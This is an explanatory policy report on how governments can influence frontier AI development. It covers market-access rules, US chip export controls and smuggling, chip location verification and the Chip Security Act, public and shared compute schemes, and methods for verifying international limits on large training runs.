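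A company is more likely to leave a market if it is small or if complying with the government's demand is expensive. Peru could ask for a copy of a safety framework a developer had already written for California, and would probably get it. If Peru demanded a six-month delay to every release, companies could stop selling there. Several states can increase their leverage by asking for the same thing, since complying in each additional state adds little to a developer's costs. According to AINews, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was confident that companies had "no economic reason" to withhold their models from the state.

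The European Commission has little leverage over a foreign company that publishes a model's weights but has no customers or staff in Europe, because the threat of losing market access doesn't work on a developer that doesn't want to sell there. The Commission could press European cloud providers not to run the model, but they can't normally see which models their customers use.

Another gap concerns unreleased models. The EU's rules apply mainly once a company puts a model on the European market, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally in the United States for months without facing them. California has more influence at this stage because the developers are there. SB 53 already requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, and SB 27's waiting period applies only to internal use.

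### Do these rules delay new models?

Companies sometimes hold products back from strictly regulated markets. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, blaming the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation, and Apple delayed its AI features there until the following spring. But Meta's dispute was mainly about using personal data for training, and Apple blamed a competition law; neither company was objecting to a safety test or a compute threshold.

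The broadest evidence is still the Centre for the Governance of AI's comparison, in which the share of releases delayed or withheld was four percentage points higher in the EU than in Britain. Britain's data protection rules are much like the EU's, so the gap is a rough guide to the effect of the EU's other rules. However, companies might also delay a European launch to translate a product or because they are short of chips.

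The American state laws have had less time to show an effect. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all based in California, have released several leading models since then. The law mostly requires companies to publish documents and report accidents, which takes little time compared with training a model. SB 27 would be a much stronger test, because it aims partly to slow companies down.

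## Controlling who gets AI chips and checking where they are

An AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre, and governments along the way can stop it. This gives a few of them influence over data centres abroad. The United States has used that influence mainly to keep the best chips out of China, and since 2025 Congress has been considering a law to check where exported chips end up.

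### Who can block the supply

Most AI chips are designed in the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan using the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which use light to print the circuits onto silicon. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor supply it with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory.

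| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Tokyo Electron and American companies | Japan, United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | NVIDIA, AMD | United States |

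The United States appears in every row because it claims authority over many goods made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, an advanced chip made in Taiwan can need an American export licence if American technology or software was used to make it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest controls, notes that the rule still applies to advanced chips bound for any country. Foreign companies have good reason to obey because they depend on American tools and customers.

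Buyers can also trick suppliers. Huawei got chips made at TSMC by buying through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. American rules now require chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer is an approved company or the factory can show otherwise.

A veto takes effect faster at some steps than at others. If the United States blocks a sale of finished chips, the buyer can't use them in its next data centre. A country that can't buy new lithography machines can keep making chips on its old ones for years. But those machines need regular maintenance, so refusing to service them would gradually reduce the country's output. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. It would also restrict sales of ASML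 and Tokyo Electron equipment and give partner governments 150 days to align their controls (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Using these vetoes costs money. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK have chip factories there, and *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a report in the newspaper 부산일보, says Congress has exempted their existing plants from the new equipment controls.

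### From a ban to licensed sales

According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), the United States began restricting chipmaking equipment for China in 2019 and AI chips in October 2022, then tightened the rules in each of the next three years. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

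The new administration preferred individual deals. That same month it announced a plan to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year, though the licence G42 received in November 2025 covered only 35,000. Its policy on China changed direction several times. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with the export limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

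In December 2025 President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect in January 2026. Officials had previously refused such sales by default, but BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires them to consider each application on its merits.

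Under the rule, the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Sales to China can't exceed half the volume made for American customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026). The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that officials still refuse, by default, sales shipped from other countries. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, where officials can count them, on their way to China.

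Few H200s have reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that a senior US official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". Exports were low partly because China's government also had to approve each import. It let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries in August. US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By December NVIDIA had stopped selling H200s under these licences.

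The allowances were large enough to matter for frontier AI. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so 100,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales would help Chinese developers train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips.

The licensing process is also open to political pressure, and the conditions on a licence offer little protection if officials don't have time to check them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

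### The November 2026 rules

BIS (2026) announced a rule to limit how much Chinese companies can rent advanced chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

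The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 on 16-bit numbers, that gives:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The limit is about 750 H100s, or fewer than 90 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore covers ordinary commercial use as well as frontier training. An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because linked data centres count as one.

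Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one may have trouble buying more chips. To comply, cloud companies will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which is part of what the abandoned know-your-customer rule would have required. But they need to check only whether the customer is Chinese or from another listed country, so the rule doesn't restrict what American or British customers train.

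The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials believe smugglers divert them. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the sale. A Brazilian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence to buy chips that Amazon can install in São Paulo without one.

### How many chips are smuggled

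Smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who studied chip tracking at CSET with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. If the chips were all as fast as an H100, their combined computing power would equal about a fifth of China's official AI computing capacity in June 2026.

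The trade is hard to police because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Most of the chips never enter the United States, so American police can't intercept them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a case in which more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, were routed to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

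Criminal charges and news investigations have exposed more than ten schemes to smuggle chips into China. The chips in these cases are only a minimum for the total, so researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the rest. The models depend on an assumption about how much smuggling has gone undetected. The same evidence implies a total of twice the known number of chips if investigators have found half of all smuggled chips, and ten times that number if they have found a tenth.

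If the total is near 450,000 chips, documented sales suggest that most of the smuggling is hidden. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* puts the money made from smuggled chips at $2.5 billion. At the price in the Russian case, about $37,500 per chip, that would buy around 67,000 chips, or 15% of the 450,000. There is nevertheless no serious dispute that smuggling happens on a large scale. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate in December that people are smuggling computers with its chips into China.

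BIS looks for smugglers using trade records, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to buyers abroad. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging can reveal where a shipment went, but not where the servers go after someone unpacks them.

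### Ways to check a chip's location

Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale. Feldgoise and his colleagues compared five kinds of method, one of which, geolocation, comes in three forms. They asked whether each method was accurate enough, secure against cheating and repeatable by inspectors, and whether an outsider could verify its result.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
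|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | Where they go afterwards |
| Mail-in inspection | That the owner can still produce a chip | Where the chip normally runs |
| Video inspection | That the owner has chips to show | Where someone made the video |
| Inventory software | What the owner's system lists | Whether the list is honest |
| GPS | A precise position, if the signal is genuine | Much inside a data centre, where reception is poor |
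| Network connections | Roughly where the chip joins the internet | Its real position, if the owner reroutes traffic |
| Ping | The furthest the chip can be from a known server | The exact building, or who is using the chip |

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were too easy to cheat, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods' costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This result concerns value for money and doesn't mean that pings would catch most smuggled chips. In an earlier study, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), the Washington think tank IAPS judged that a software-only version was feasible for less than $1 million. Existing chips could receive it in an update, so NVIDIA would not have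 to redesign them.

Feldgoise still wants inspections as a follow-up. If a chip fails its ping, an inspector can visit the data centre, read serial numbers and ask the operator where the missing machines went.

### What a ping proves

A ping measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to a chip and back. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close. In optical fibre, signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to make the journey twice, so:

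maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a company in Johor, Malaysia, buys a chip, and a server in nearby Singapore pings it. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km from the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even a signal travelling through the air at the full speed of light would take more than 17 milliseconds to make the round trip.

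A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shenzhen or in Johor on a congested network. The server can send many pings and use the fastest reply, and several servers in different places can narrow down the area. Cheating is difficult because an owner can delay a signal to make a chip look further away but can't speed it up to make the chip look closer, so IAPS considers pings harder to fake than GPS, though less precise.

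CSET puts the best accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This would require accounting for all but about a third of a millisecond of delay. It is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish Johor from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait.

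The server must also know which chip is answering. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. If someone with physical access extracted the key, another device in Malaysia could answer while the real chip worked in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising chips by tiny differences in their hardware instead. The method identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

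A chip that never connects to the internet can't respond to a location check. The lack of a response might be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show where the chip is. Even a perfect location reading doesn't show who is using the chip. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a 2025 opinion article in Tech Policy Press, argues that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, which looks too pessimistic now that NVIDIA has begun doing something similar.

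### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make some form of location verification compulsory for advanced chips sold abroad. A House committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a campaigner for an AI pause, quotes its main provisions and criticises its deadlines:

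| Step | Deadline in the May 2025 version | Deadline in the March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| A rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
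| Commerce Department requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The mechanism could be software, a feature of the chip or regular visits by auditors. The Commerce Department would decide which to accept. Rehman objects that the bill describes the audits only as "periodic", and argues that inspectors would need to arrive at random or with little notice so that owners couldn't move chips in advance. The department could also, but wouldn't have to, keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which might later help to verify a treaty.

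The reporting duty may be the most useful part of the bill. The original version would have required exporters to report credible evidence that a chip had been diverted. The March version would also require a report if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip had not been diverted. A smuggler could then no longer avoid attention just by keeping a chip offline.

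In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its member NVIDIA was apparently more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

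Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But on 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It is therefore hard to call location tracking infeasible. It is fairer to call it untested, because nobody has shown how well the software works against a smuggler trying to defeat it.

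NVIDIA's own requirement has gaps that a law could fill. The company hasn't given a start date, and the requirement covers neoclouds rather than every foreign buyer. NVIDIA also has a conflict of interest when it checks customers who buy its chips. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that NVIDIA is appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board. The company has not said that an outside body will check the results.

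The Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, and he gave it on 3 December. The bill text negotiators released on 8 December includes it, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report. Both houses still had to vote, and negotiators may have changed the March deadlines.

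The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, which would make it harder for a president acting alone to reverse the policy.

### Chips that limit their own use

Some proposals go further than locating chips and would let a government control what they do. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. In one possible design, the chip would store a digital permit that expired every few weeks. If the issuer refused to renew it, the chip would slow down or stop.

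Unlike export controls, remote disabling would also work on chips that are already abroad. The American government could disable a smuggled chip without finding it, provided the smuggler couldn't alter the hardware. It could also disable a legally purchased chip in France or Brazil. Many foreign buyers would see this as the kill switch they already fear, and it would give them a strong reason to buy Chinese chips.

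The Chip Security Act includes a clause stating that it doesn't require kill switches or geofencing (making a chip stop outside an approved area), according to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. Companies would keep the location data and contact officials only when something looked wrong. Stronger mechanisms would have to wait for the Commerce Department's assessment, which could take until late 2028.

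These ideas are at very different stages:

| Function | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reporting approximate location | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
| Identifying a chip by its hardware | Small-scale tests |
| Refusing to run without a current licence | A planned bill |
| Limiting high-speed links between chips | A research proposal |

The last two would do most for AI safety. A limit on links could prevent a large training run anywhere in the world, while location data can't distinguish a dangerous run from a harmless one. But they would need the most protection against tampering, since an owner would gain much more by defeating a limit on performance than by faking a location. Even if the technology were ready tomorrow, developers would already have millions of chips without it, so the limits would become effective only as those chips became obsolete.

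### Countries that make no part of the chip

Peru can't veto chip sales, but it can control which chips enter its territory. It makes no AI chips and has to import them all, so its customs service could record every large shipment, with the buyer's name and the address of the data centre. China's approval of individual H200 deliveries shows that import permission can be as effective as an export licence. Peru would need much less capacity than China to run such a scheme, because it would have few shipments to check.

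A customs record of AI chips would help Peru find any large cluster built there later, and officials could make registration a condition of importing the chips. The record would not help with models that Peruvians use over the internet, because those run on chips that never enter the country.

Host countries might also ask for the location data that American rules will generate. Malaysia could use it to check whether chips registered at a site in Johor are still there. NVIDIA's software can currently support audits by the US government, but nothing obliges the company to share the results with the host country. Malaysia has some bargaining power because American officials need its help to inspect buildings and arrest smugglers.

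The November rules could otherwise leave such countries with less control over their own data centres. The exemption for buyers with American headquarters makes it easier for American companies than for Brazilian ones to expand in Brazil. If local companies fall behind, Brazil will have to deal with foreign operators to learn what the data centres on its territory are running.

A country can reduce its dependence on either the United States or China by buying from both. Techkoll reported in December that Malaysia is building two sovereign AI systems, one with American technology and the other with Chinese. Egan warns that worries about relying on the United States may increase demand for alternatives. That would give buyers more choice but weaken any safety rule that depended on American control of the supply. A government that refused chips with usage limits could buy chips without them,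 if Chinese companies made enough to export.

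## Public compute, shared compute and agreements between states

Buying chips from both the United States and China gives a country a choice of suppliers, but no say over data centres abroad. To get more influence, its government could own some machines, pool resources with other governments, or negotiate limits with the countries that host most of the world's compute.

### Computers that governments pay for

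Public compute is computing power that a government owns or pays for and allocates to chosen users. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compares schemes in China, the EU, France, India, Britain and the United States. It draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. The institute found that a state can run the computers itself, fund an independent body to run them, partner with companies, subsidise a private provider, or give users vouchers. Most schemes mix these methods because governments want private expertise, but the institute warns that this risks giving up public control.

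Three of the schemes now look like this:

| Scheme | Who runs the machines | Who can use them | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Research Resource | Two universities | Researchers, public bodies, smaller companies | 5,448 NVIDIA chips at Bristol, plus a smaller system at Cambridge |
| EU AI Factories | A joint European body and its member states | Researchers, public bodies, companies | 19 sites in 16 countries |
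| IndiaAI Mission | Private companies, with subsidies | Start-ups, universities, companies | More than 38,000 GPUs |

The Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, uses NVIDIA's GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each chip is about as fast as an H100. National Technology News reported that Cambridge has replaced its machine, Dawn, with Zenith, which is six times as powerful. The EU's AI factories are a €2.6 billion investment, according to EuroHPC JU, the body that manages them.

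These public systems are much smaller than a private frontier cluster. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips by December 2025. That is 18 times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. If Isambard-AI did nothing else, it would need about 53 days to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and almost a year and a half for 10²⁶.

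Britain plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030 and to spend up to £2 billion on public compute, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Twenty copies of Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer would have only about 7% of the current capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th on the TOP500 list in a year, according to Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026).

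Users get only a small part of these machines. The largest of Britain's standard awards was 150,000 GPU hours over six months, which at 40% utilisation gives:

150,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 2% of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. India also divides its compute among many users. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that India had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU hours for 237 projects by August 2026. All 38,000 GPUs could supply those hours in about ten days. If every chip were an H100, the projects would have about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, barely enough to train one model above the EU threshold.

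The Indian government doesn't own these GPUs. Fourteen companies won bids to supply them, and they will probably offer capacity to foreign firms too, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government can decide who gets the GPU hours it subsidises, but not who gets the rest.

*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that even the subsidy is a mistake. Compute takes more than 40% of the mission's budget, although its price is falling anyway, and Sahdev would rather pay for data in India's many languages. This is a good argument if the aim is to help Indian developers, but a weaker one if the aim is control, because the government gains no power over chips in someone else's data centre when they get cheaper.

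Salmon also reports an official estimate that national programmes meet about 15% of British demand for advanced compute. That can't be a share of computing hours, because the same study puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year and Isambard-AI can supply only about 48 million. The 15% probably reflects the survey sample, which is likely to have over-represented people who already use the national machines.

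### Do these schemes require safety?

A government that gives away computing time can set conditions that applicants have good reason to accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that some schemes set safety requirements, but that the most common conditions concern open publication and licences. China requires large language models to be registered, and India forbids users from reselling their compute.

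Britain's conditions for using public compute come closest to a safety requirement. UKRI, the national research funding agency, asks reviewers of larger projects whether applicants have identified the ethical issues in their work and planned how to manage them. The grant terms for Isambard-AI, published in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, list AI safety research as one of the machine's purposes and require approval for work that raises ethical issues. Neither UKRI's review questions nor the grant terms require users to test models for dangerous abilities. According to EuroHPC JU, users of Europe's AI Factories promise to acknowledge the machines in their publications, take part in events and submit a final report.

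Such a test could be worth adding even for small projects. A single large British award could exceed the 10²³ FLOP threshold that the revoked American order set for biological models. According to *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), the government invited researchers "developing frontier AI capabilities" to use the machines in 2025, and its priorities included biosciences, defence and national security. UKRI could require a biological risk assessment for the few projects that need one, and the universities could withdraw access from anyone who ignored it.

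Public compute gives a state strong control over a small number of users. It can also support safety research that companies neglect, and give government evaluators machines of their own. But it gives the state no power over a private company training a much larger model elsewhere.

This limited benefit comes with more environmental harm in poorer countries. In *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) modelled a cluster of 1,024 H100s in several countries. With the same cooling overhead, it would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in Bangladesh, 1,964 in Kenya and 412 in Sweden, because their electricity comes from different sources. In the United Arab Emirates, evaporative cooling would use 34 million litres of water a year, though immersing the chips in liquid instead would cut that by 98%.

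A cluster of this size would take almost eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Syed and colleagues recommend that countries short of water and power build small language models instead. This makes sense for public services but leaves frontier AI to others.

### Europe's shared machines

Several governments can buy a larger machine together than any of them would alone. EuroHPC, founded in 2018, is the main example. The European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members sit on its board, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that half of the computing time is reserved for researchers based in the EU, while member states can allocate the rest.

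The EU also wants to build up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare their progress with that of the Abilene data centre. In June 2025, the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories, and Abilene received its first chips. A year later, Abilene had been running for months, but nobody had started building a gigafactory. Governments need time to agree on sites and conditions, and companies may have moved on to much larger machines by the time a shared one opens.

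### The Carnegie proposal for a coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a looser kind of cooperation. Democracies would secure the supply chain, adopt some common rules and help companies build data centres in one another's countries, but they would not buy machines together. The group would have no formal structure, and its members would not have to agree on every part of AI policy.

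The argument starts with a financial model of a 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries. The model adds up each site's revenue and costs over twelve years and its final value, discounting future money at about 6% a year. It assumes that an hour on one GB200 chip sells for $10 at first, that customers use 70% of the capacity and that the owner replaces the chips every four years.

In the United States the site is worth about $10 billion, and these changes would reduce its value by:

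| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |

The paper concludes that speed matters more than cheap electricity or low taxes. Projects take about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

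The cost of delay is less of a discovery than it looks. If a site worth $10 billion opens a year late and nothing else changes, discounting alone reduces its value by:

$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ $570 million

This is almost exactly the model's result, so the figure depends mainly on the choice of 6%. At 10%, the loss would be about $900 million. An AI developer could lose even more if a competitor released a better model in the meantime. The ranking of countries is less certain because it relies on rough estimates of building times, leaves out early planning and land permits, and assumes that compute sells for the same price everywhere. The paper describes its conclusions as tentative, and its main estimates for the UAE leave out the effects of the war with Iran.

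The coalition would draw on Canada's hydroelectric power, Australia's sun and minerals, and northern Europe's wind and cool climate. Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea hold key positions in the chip supply chain. Europe and Norway could also supply capital.

The United States would avoid its crowded grid and growing local opposition, and depend less on the Gulf. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, which shows the risk of concentrating compute in the Gulf. The other members would get tax revenue, local computing capacity and more say over how companies develop AI.

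The proposal's safety measures include joint research on frontier AI and shared standards for transparency and incident reports. Members could also recognise each other's safety tests, and could get easier access to chips in return for common security standards. The proposal does not include a joint power to shut down a dangerous system. In an emergency, whichever governments have "the ability and the will" would be expected to respond.

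### What a group could bargain with

A small state that sets strict conditions for data centres may lose them to its neighbours. If twenty states set the same conditions, a developer has fewer places to go. The group also offers more customers, and may include a country whose companies make essential parts for the chips.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare such a group to OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give the countries hosting it influence if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. AI companies can't stockpile computing time, so they would feel the loss at once.

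The comparison with oil has limits. OPEC governments mostly control their own oil, while American companies run much of the compute outside the United States. A government that closed a data centre would also harm its own hospitals and businesses, and companies would be slower to build there again.

Fast approval is a more practical bargaining tool. Opening a 100 MW site a year earlier is worth about $550 million to the developer. In return for faster approval, a government could ask for the right to inspect the site, reports on large training runs, and shutdown equipment that also controls the generators. But if checking these conditions delayed the opening by three months, the developer would lose about a third of the benefit.

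Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead the coalition. This would give the coalition most of the world's AI compute, but smaller members would have little power over American companies if the US government sided with those companies. They acknowledge that allies doubt that the United States is reliable. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has advocated coalitions of middle powers, and France and the UAE are pursuing a joint data centre project worth more than $30 billion. A coalition without the United States would be freer to disagree with it, but would still need American chips.

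Another objection is that the plan would speed up AI development. The paper says the aim is to move compute towards democracies, not to accelerate the overall buildout. That would work if a shortage of chips were holding companies back, since a chip installed in Finland couldn't also go to Texas. But the paper quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that the biggest problem is power. If chips are sitting unused for lack of electricity, faster grid connections will bring more of them into use.

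The proposal argues that a clear lead for democracies would make AI safer, because companies and governments would feel less pressure to cut corners. It also argues that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide accidents. A lead could give members more time, but nothing in the proposal commits them to use it for safety. China could also respond by building faster, and it would have no reason to follow the coalition's rules. Limits on the most powerful AI would need an agreement that includes both China and the United States.

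### Checking a limit on large training runs

Two rivals are unlikely to accept such limits unless each can check that the other is complying. Suppose they agree that nobody will start a training run above 10²⁸ FLOP without notifying the other side. A 90-day run of that size needs about 180,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips and 460 MW, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period needs only a hundredth as many chips, so a limit on the very largest runs is much easier to check than a lower one.

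*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to check whether countries are complying with an AI agreement. It groups them by how much help they need from the country under suspicion. Satellite monitoring requires no help, inspectors need permission to enter, and some technical checks need special rules for the chips. A full system would combine these methods in roughly five steps.

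Each country would declare its large data centres, listing their owners, locations, power supply and number of chips. Governments could do this now, and the EU's energy reports and the former American reporting duty are precedents. A declaration proves little by itself, but inspectors can compare it with other evidence, and if anyone finds a large data centre missing from the list, the omission is itself a violation.

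Analysts use satellite and power data to compare each declaration with the site's cooling equipment and substation. If a country declares 20,000 H100s at a site, the site should need about 28 MW, so equipment for 100 MW could mean that some chips were not declared. Analysts can also search for undeclared sites. Epoch AI has shown that public images are already enough to find very large ones, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But a developer willing to spread the training run over three years would need only about 38 MW, and a site that small is much harder to find, though the model might well be out of date by the time it was finished.

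**Inspections.** Inspectors visit the site and compare the chips' serial numbers with the declaration. They don't need to check every chip. If 5% of the declared chips are missing, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors need to check about 300. They must choose the sample themselves and give the owner little warning. Arms control inspectors have long done similar work with weapons, but no international agreement yet gives anyone the right to do it in AI data centres.

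**Chip inventories.** Inspectors add up all the chips that factories have made and subtract those that are declared, broken or in storage. Any left over could be in a secret site. This is practical for new chips because few factories make advanced ones, and location verification could help keep the records accurate. Older chips are harder to account for. If smugglers did bring 450,000 into China, and someone could gather them in one place, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP in about eleven months.

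An inventory would also need records from Chinese factories, because TSMC's records don't cover the chips made there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, so the gap in TSMC's records is small for now, but it will grow if Chinese production does.

Even if inspectors find every chip, they still have to learn what the chips did. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit named after a language model, proposes a method. During training, chips would occasionally save a record of the model's parameters. The developer would later have to show which training data and settings produced them. Inspectors could repeat short, randomly chosen sections of the training to see whether they got the same result, without repeating the whole run.

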